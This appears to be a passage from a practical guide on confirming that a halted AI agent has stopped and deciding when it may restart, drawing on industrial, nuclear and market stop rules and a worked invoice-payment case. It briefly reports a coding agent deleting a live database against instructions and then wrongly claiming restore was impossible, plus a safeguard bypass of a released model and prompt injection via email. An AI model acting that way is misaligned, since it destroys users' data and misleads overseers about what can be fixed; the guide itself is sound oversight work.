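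How long to watch an agent after a halt depends on how often it normally acts. If it makes two payments a second, even a short silence after the queue has cleared is evidence that it has stopped. But a running agent that acts at random, about once every ten minutes on average, has about a 5% chance of doing nothing for half an hour. A useful minimum is therefore three times the average gap between actions, plus the longest time an action can spend in a queue.

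For a slow agent, sending a test action is quicker. An engineer can use the agent's credential to submit a one-penny payment to the company's own account and see whether the gateway refuses it. A refusal shows only that this route is closed, so the engineer has to repeat the test on every route the agent could use.

### When the answer is "cannot tell"

A stop should count as failed if evidence that it worked is missing. A monthly test that ends in "cannot tell" is therefore also a failure, even if the agent later turns out to have stopped. Liu and colleagues' monitor distinguishes two other results that call for different responses. "Partial" means some gateways have not confirmed the block, and staff can go straight to those. "Violated" means an effect went through after the revocation, so someone has to deal with that effect even if there is no further activity.

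Sometimes only the view has failed. If the bank's website is down, a telephone call to the bank may settle the matter. That call needs a time limit, because the agent may be working while the phone rings. When the limit passes, staff should leave the first stop in force and move to a broader channel. For the payment agent, the plan might be:

| Step | Action | Move on if unconfirmed after | What else it stops |
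|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press the desk button, which closes the gateway | 30 seconds | Nothing |
| 2 | Open the breaker for the agent's server | 1 minute | Other programs on that server |
| 3 | Have the bank block the agent's login | 5 minutes | Anything that shares the login |
| 4 | Have the bank freeze the account | No further step | All payments, including wages |

Each step depends on different things from the one before, and that difference matters more than how drastic the step is. If two people are present, one can call the bank while the other walks to the breaker.

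A similar threshold applies to escalation. Suppose opening the breaker would cost £5,000 in interrupted work whether or not the agent is still running, and a faulty agent would do £36,000 of harm in the next minute. Opening the breaker is cheaper on average if the chance that the agent is still running is above about 1 in 7. Few people could estimate that chance during an incident, so the organisation should do this calculation beforehand and write the result into the plan as a time limit.

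If staff still cannot tell whether the halt worked after the last step, the duty officer should keep the incident open, ask the bank to treat every recent payment from the account as suspect, and have someone keep watching the list of transfers.

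## When a halted agent may resume

Once staff have confirmed that an agent has stopped, somebody will want to restart it. For machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation separates reset from restart by requiring that releasing an emergency stop "only permit restarting". Whoever releases the button may not see a colleague reaching into the far end of the machine, so the operator must be able to check that nobody is in danger, or the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get clear.

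Halt controls for agents often combine the two acts. Users of *Panic Command (The Kill Switch)*, the halt-file add-on for Claude Code, resume work by deleting the file, and any agent the file was blocking then continues. The stricter check described earlier also ends the run, so deleting the file only allows a new run to start.

### Machines and agents that start by themselves

If the power fails while a saw is running and nobody switches the saw off, it may start again when the power returns, perhaps while someone is clearing the blade. Large motors usually have a no-volt release, a breaker that opens when the power fails and stays open until someone resets it. Under the Machinery Regulation, losing or regaining a network connection likewise must not start a machine unexpectedly or keep it from stopping after a stop command.

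An agent can restart unexpectedly in several ways. A supervisor program may relaunch it, a server may boot when power returns, or a scheduler may begin the nightly run. On Linux, a systemd timer with the "Persistent" setting enabled runs a missed job as soon as the timer is reactivated. An engineer who reactivates the timer after an incident, intending only to restore tomorrow's schedule, could start the agent immediately.

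The stop should be stored outside the agent, for example on the gateway's disk, so that it survives a reboot. The supervisor can then relaunch the agent's process any number of times, but the gateway refuses every action until a named person gives a separate start order. The Machinery Regulation lets machines in automatic mode restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. An agent that crashes while summarising news could reasonably restart the same way, but the supervisor has to distinguish a crash from an ordered stop, because an agent that somebody deliberately stopped should not restart without intervention.

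Before a supervisor remotely starts an autonomous mobile machine, the regulation also requires that they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and that its protective devices are working. Similarly, the person restarting a payment agent should have the bank's list of transfers open and know that the stop button works.

### Four rules for restarting

Older fields disagree about what has to happen before a restart, because they stop things for different reasons.

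In American workplaces, a worker who services a machine isolates it from its energy supply and puts a personal padlock on the switch. Under OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the federal rule on this practice, workers must inspect the machine, check that everyone is clear, remove the locks, and tell the people affected before anyone starts it. Each worker removes their own lock. If that worker has left the site, the employer may have the lock removed under a documented procedure, but must try to contact the worker and make sure they know it has been removed before they return to work there. The rule is meant to protect people servicing the machine, and it doesn't require anyone to find out why the machine stopped.

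eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the federal rule for chemical plants, requires a pre-startup safety review when a plant is new or when a modification changes its documented safety information. The review confirms that the equipment matches its design, that procedures are adequate, and that the operators have finished their training. An emergency shutdown alone does not trigger the review, and the plant needs only written steps for starting up again. But a repair that alters the process can trigger it, which is the part most useful for agents. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a failed valve for an identical one, from its procedures for managing change. Giving an agent a newer model or a rewritten prompt is not a replacement in kind, even if the change took a minute.

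Nuclear plants have to look for the cause of an unplanned shutdown before restarting. In February 1983, an automatic signal to shut down the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had no effect because two circuit breakers stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators then discovered that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual control at almost the same moment, and the plant had restarted with a broken emergency stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in Generic Letter 83-28 by telling plant operators to describe how they would analyse each unplanned shutdown and decide that restarting was safe. They had to compare what happened with what should have happened. For unexplained shutdowns, the Commission gave the example of consulting a competent group, such as the plant's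 review committee, before anyone authorises the restart.

Stock exchanges resume trading after a fixed time. Before 3:25 p.m., US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt was triggered on four days in March 2020. On 16 March, the index kept falling after trading resumed and closed about 12% down. The halt gives traders time to absorb news and find buyers, and the exchange does not have to establish why prices fell.

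| Regime | What ends the stop | Who decides | Must someone look for the cause first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout/tagout | Inspection, people clear, every lock removed | The workers who applied the locks | No |
| Pre-startup safety review | Proof that a new or altered plant is ready | The employer | No, though the plant must investigate serious incidents |
| Review after a reactor trip | Analysis of the shutdown against set criteria | Designated reviewers | Yes; an independent group helps if they can't find it |
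| Market-wide trading halt | 15 minutes, or the next trading day | The exchange's rules | No |

### When a timer is enough

A timer suits a stop whose cause is likely to pass by itself. Let r be the chance that the fault will still be there when the timer ends, H the harm the agent would do before the next stop, and W the cost of keeping it halted while people investigate:

**let the timer restart the agent if r × H is less than W**

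Suppose the payment agent can make at most 10 payments a minute, each wrong payment costs £300, and an automatic trip would catch a recurring fault within a minute. H is then £3,000. If an investigation would cost £500 in delayed work, the timer is cheaper when the chance of a lasting fault is below 1 in 6. The chance could plausibly be that low if the agent stopped because the bank's systems were briefly unavailable, but not if it was paying the wrong people, because waiting 15 minutes doesn't correct an agent's settings.

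Restarting on a timer can also let an agent repeat the same mistake all day. If the fault persisted and the timer restarted the agent after 15 minutes, the agent would run for one minute in every 16. Over eight hours it would restart 30 times and send 300 wrong payments, costing £90,000. A sensible rule allows one automatic restart a day and, after a second stop, keeps the agent halted until a person clears the stop.

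Operators should have evidence about what caused the halt before they restart an agent if its actions are hard to undo, if someone may have tampered with it, or if the halt channel malfunctioned, as at Salem. Restarting on a timer is also a poor choice when a person pressed the stop, because that person may have seen something the automatic trip cannot measure.

### The restart procedure

The steps below suit an agent that may have done harm. Several of them destroy evidence or grant new powers, so the order matters.

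1. Confirm the stop from records the agent cannot change. An agent whose status is "cannot tell" is not ready for a restart.
2. Preserve the logs, the agent's context and memory files, its settings, and the version of the model it was using.
3. List every action as complete, half-complete or not begun.
4. Repair or reverse the harmful ones.
5. Find the cause, or bound it by showing which actions it could affect.
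6. Discard the stale context and begin a new session.
7. Issue new credentials with narrower permissions.
8. Get approval from someone other than the agent's owner.
9. Run the agent at low volume, with a person checking the results.
10. Widen its work in stages, with a written limit that would stop it again.

Someone should copy the logs before starting repairs, because a repair may overwrite the record it relies on. A reboot can also erase the agent's working memory, so they should copy whatever is still readable first.

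The third step requires more than noting each task's progress. Zhu and Wang explain that what a halted task leaves behind depends on how far it had got. Staff can often discard a task that the agent had only proposed. A task that another system has accepted may sit in a queue that survives a restart, one already executing may have passed credentials to other programs, and one near completion may take effect while staff are writing the list. Staff therefore need to check each entry with the system that would carry out the action.

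Old context is dangerous because the world changes during a halt. *Panic Command* warns that a resumed agent may be working from an outdated conversation and orphaned tool results. An agent stopped on Friday might treat an invoice as unpaid even though a clerk paid it on Saturday. The old context may also contain whatever caused the trouble, such as a malicious instruction in an email. Investigators need a copy of it, but the new session should start from the reconciled list. Someone should also read any memory file the agent will load, since it can carry the same instruction into a clean session.

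With new credentials, leftovers from the old run can't take effect during the new one. Issuing them is also a chance to remove permissions that the incident showed the agent didn't need. For example, an invoice agent that only pays existing suppliers can lose its permission to add payees.

The agent's owner usually bears the losses from a halt and hears the complaints, so somebody else should approve the restart. In a small firm, this could be the accountant. For a large firm, a good model is group lockout, in which every worker attaches a personal lock to a shared box. Finance, security and the engineers could each place a hold on the agent, and the gateway would accept a start order only after all three had lifted their holds. A chat message reading "please don't restart" is more like a tag than a lock. OSHA warns that tags provide no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security.

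### The invoice agent stopped at item 412

Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 invoices in order when a clerk notices an odd bank account number and presses the stop. The screen shows item 412. Restarting from item 1 could pay more than 400 suppliers twice. The bank may or may not have received payment 412 before the agent lost contact, so restarting from item 412 could pay that supplier twice, and restarting from item 413 could leave that supplier unpaid.

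A unique transaction key, which programmers call an idempotency key, solves this problem. The harness logs the key before each payment and sends it with the request. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first payment instead of making another. The key has to come from the invoice, for example the supplier's number joined to the invoice number. If the harness generated a random key at each attempt, the bank would treat the second attempt as a new payment.

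Staff compare the harness's log, the invoices and the bank's list of transfers, and find that the invoices from item 398 onward came from a second file with an extra column, and the agent read the wrong column as the account number.

| Items | What the records show | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–397 | Paid correctly | Leave them alone |
| 398–411 | Paid to the wrong accounts | Ask the bank to recall all 14, then approve corrected payments |
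| 412 | Key in the log, no reply from the bank | Ask the bank whether it has the key |
| 413–1,000 | No key in the log and no transfer | Hold all 588 |

If the bank never received the key for item 412, staff can correct the account number and send the payment. If the bank has already paid, staff need to recall that payment along with the 14 others. Resending the original request would not cause a double payment, but it would send the money to the wrong account if the first attempt had not arrived.

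The corrected payments for items 398 to 411 need new keys, since the old ones would only return the old results. A new key also removes the protection against paying twice, so a person should approve each corrected payment and record which payment it replaces. Staff should also check items 413 onwards against the bank's list. An agent that works on several invoices at once may have paid item 415 before item 412, and staff couldn't tell that from the number on the screen.

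Keys can miss duplicates in two other cases. First, a provider may discard a key before the agent resumes. Stripe, a payments company, can do so after 24 hours, so a request repeated after a halt from Friday to Monday could count as new. Second, clerks who pay urgent invoices by hand during the halt may not use a key, so someone has to mark those invoices as paid before the agent resumes.

### The half-open trial

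A software circuit breaker controls when a program may retry a service that has been failing. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in *Release It!* (2007). The breaker sits between the program and the service, and while it is closed, requests pass. After too many failures, it opens and refuses requests immediately. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed; otherwise it opens again and the wait restarts.

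The half-open state suits a restarted agent, with two changes. An ordinary breaker starts the trial on a timer, but here a person should start it once the earlier steps are complete. The trial also needs a different test of success, because an ordinary breaker counts error messages and the bank accepted all 14 of the invoice agent's wrong payments without an error. During the trial, the gateway should hold each payment while a clerk compares it with the invoice.

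The trial must include the conditions that caused the fault. Ten invoices from the first file would all pass without showing whether the agent can handle the second. The clerk could release items 413 to 422 one at a time, since they have the extra column, then let the agent process 50 more with spot checks, and then the rest. Lockout rules similarly let workers remove the locks to test a machine, but they must clear the area first and isolate the machine again afterwards if servicing is to continue.

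Rare faults need longer trials. If a fault affects 1 invoice in 50 at random, a trial of ten invoices has about an 82% chance of missing it. The clerk would have to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The number needed is roughly three divided by the fault rate, so a fault that affects 1 invoice in 10,000 would need about 30,000.

### The agent's explanation and promises

A halted agent can usually explain fluently what went wrong, and it often promises not to do it again, like the OpenClaw agent in its apology. The explanation is worth reading because it can suggest what to check. If the invoice agent mentions an extra column, for example, an engineer can check the file in a minute.

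An agent's explanation of what went wrong is weak evidence until somebody has checked it. The agent may have no access to the cause. If it lost an instruction when its software shortened the conversation, it cannot see what is missing, but it will tend to give a reason anyway if asked. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

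A promise from the agent is even less useful, because it changes nothing outside the model, even if it is saved in the agent's memory. The person approving the restart should ask what has changed in the permissions, the gateway or the code. A gateway rule that refuses payments to any account number missing from the supplier register would have blocked all 14 wrong payments.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

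The best-known restart in AI so far involved two models rather than a runaway agent. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

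According to a source in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

The government's reason was national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the warning. Another, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls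 on Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if such a bypass were enough for a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, but Anthropic found that it exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same.

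Outsiders can examine the comparison Anthropic published but not the government's assessment, which remains unpublished. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified at a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that it did not go through a review by other agencies, which Kessler said the law did not require.

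The models came back in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows named organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, for the first stage, Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The more capable model therefore returned first, but only to a small group of users the government trusted.

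Before the full return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, and that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extremely strong. The 99% figure covers only that technique. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

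Lutnick's letter lifted the controls based on commitments from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) lists these in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* as detecting and addressing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

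This return had a specific fix, an outside test, a small first group and a way to stop again. Perez describes it as sequenced and conditioned on evidence, an approach that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. But the government published no condition for the return when it imposed the controls, so customers could not tell whether to plan for three days or three months. It is still unclear whether the classifier or the commitments mattered more. Whoever stops an agent can avoid this uncertainty by writing down, on the same day, what evidence would end the halt and who will judge it.

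### The costs of staying halted

A halt that does little harm in its first hour can do much more if it continues. Suppliers charge for late payment and then stop delivering, and staff under pressure may give their own logins to another tool that nobody has checked. The owner should know when the harm will next increase sharply, such as on the date wages are due, and schedule the restart decision before then.

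Manual work can relieve much of the pressure to restart the agent quickly. The four clerks in the earlier example could finish the 588 held invoices in about five hours, so that batch wouldn't require a rushed restart. If the halt lasts longer, the agent will return to a backlog, and its owner will be tempted to skip the low-volume stage when the most payments are waiting. Giving the urgent part of the backlog to the clerks and keeping the agent's cap is safer.

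### After a false alarm

A false alarm justifies a shorter procedure, but not an immediate restart. The stop may have interrupted a payment or left a database half-changed, so staff still have to confirm that the agent has stopped, list its unfinished actions and start a fresh session. They can usually skip issuing new credentials and running the long trial.

An alarm should be ruled false only when someone can explain what caused it. If a monitor counted each payment twice, for example, an engineer can show the duplicate entries and correct the monitor. If engineers looked and found nothing wrong, the agent should take the longer route. In Tyler, Texas, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine went back into service after engineers failed to reproduce its fault, and it overdosed a second patient.

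### When nobody finds the cause

Failing to reproduce a fault is even weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a radiation machine, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If staff preserved the inputs and settings, they can replay the task 200 times with the payment tool disconnected. If six of those replays went wrong, they would reveal a fault that a single replay would probably miss. Replays are less informative if the provider has since changed the model.

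If the cause remains unknown, the owner can still limit the harm a recurrence could do. Even if nobody had discovered the extra column, the gateway could refuse unfamiliar account numbers, hold each payment for an hour, and stop the agent after £1,000 of unexplained transfers. The person approving the restart would then be accepting a known maximum loss, and wouldn't need to believe the fault was gone. This works only if the limits cover every way the agent could do harm.

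Long observation alone will rarely show that an agent is safe to resume. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 invoices, an agent that handles 1,000 a week would have to run for about 30 weeks without it to give 95% confidence that the fault has become rarer. People who did not build the agent and do not depend on it should decide whether it resumes, as after an unexplained reactor trip. They may decide that it can only draft payments for a clerk to send. If even one recurrence would be intolerable and no outside limit can prevent it, the agent should stay off.
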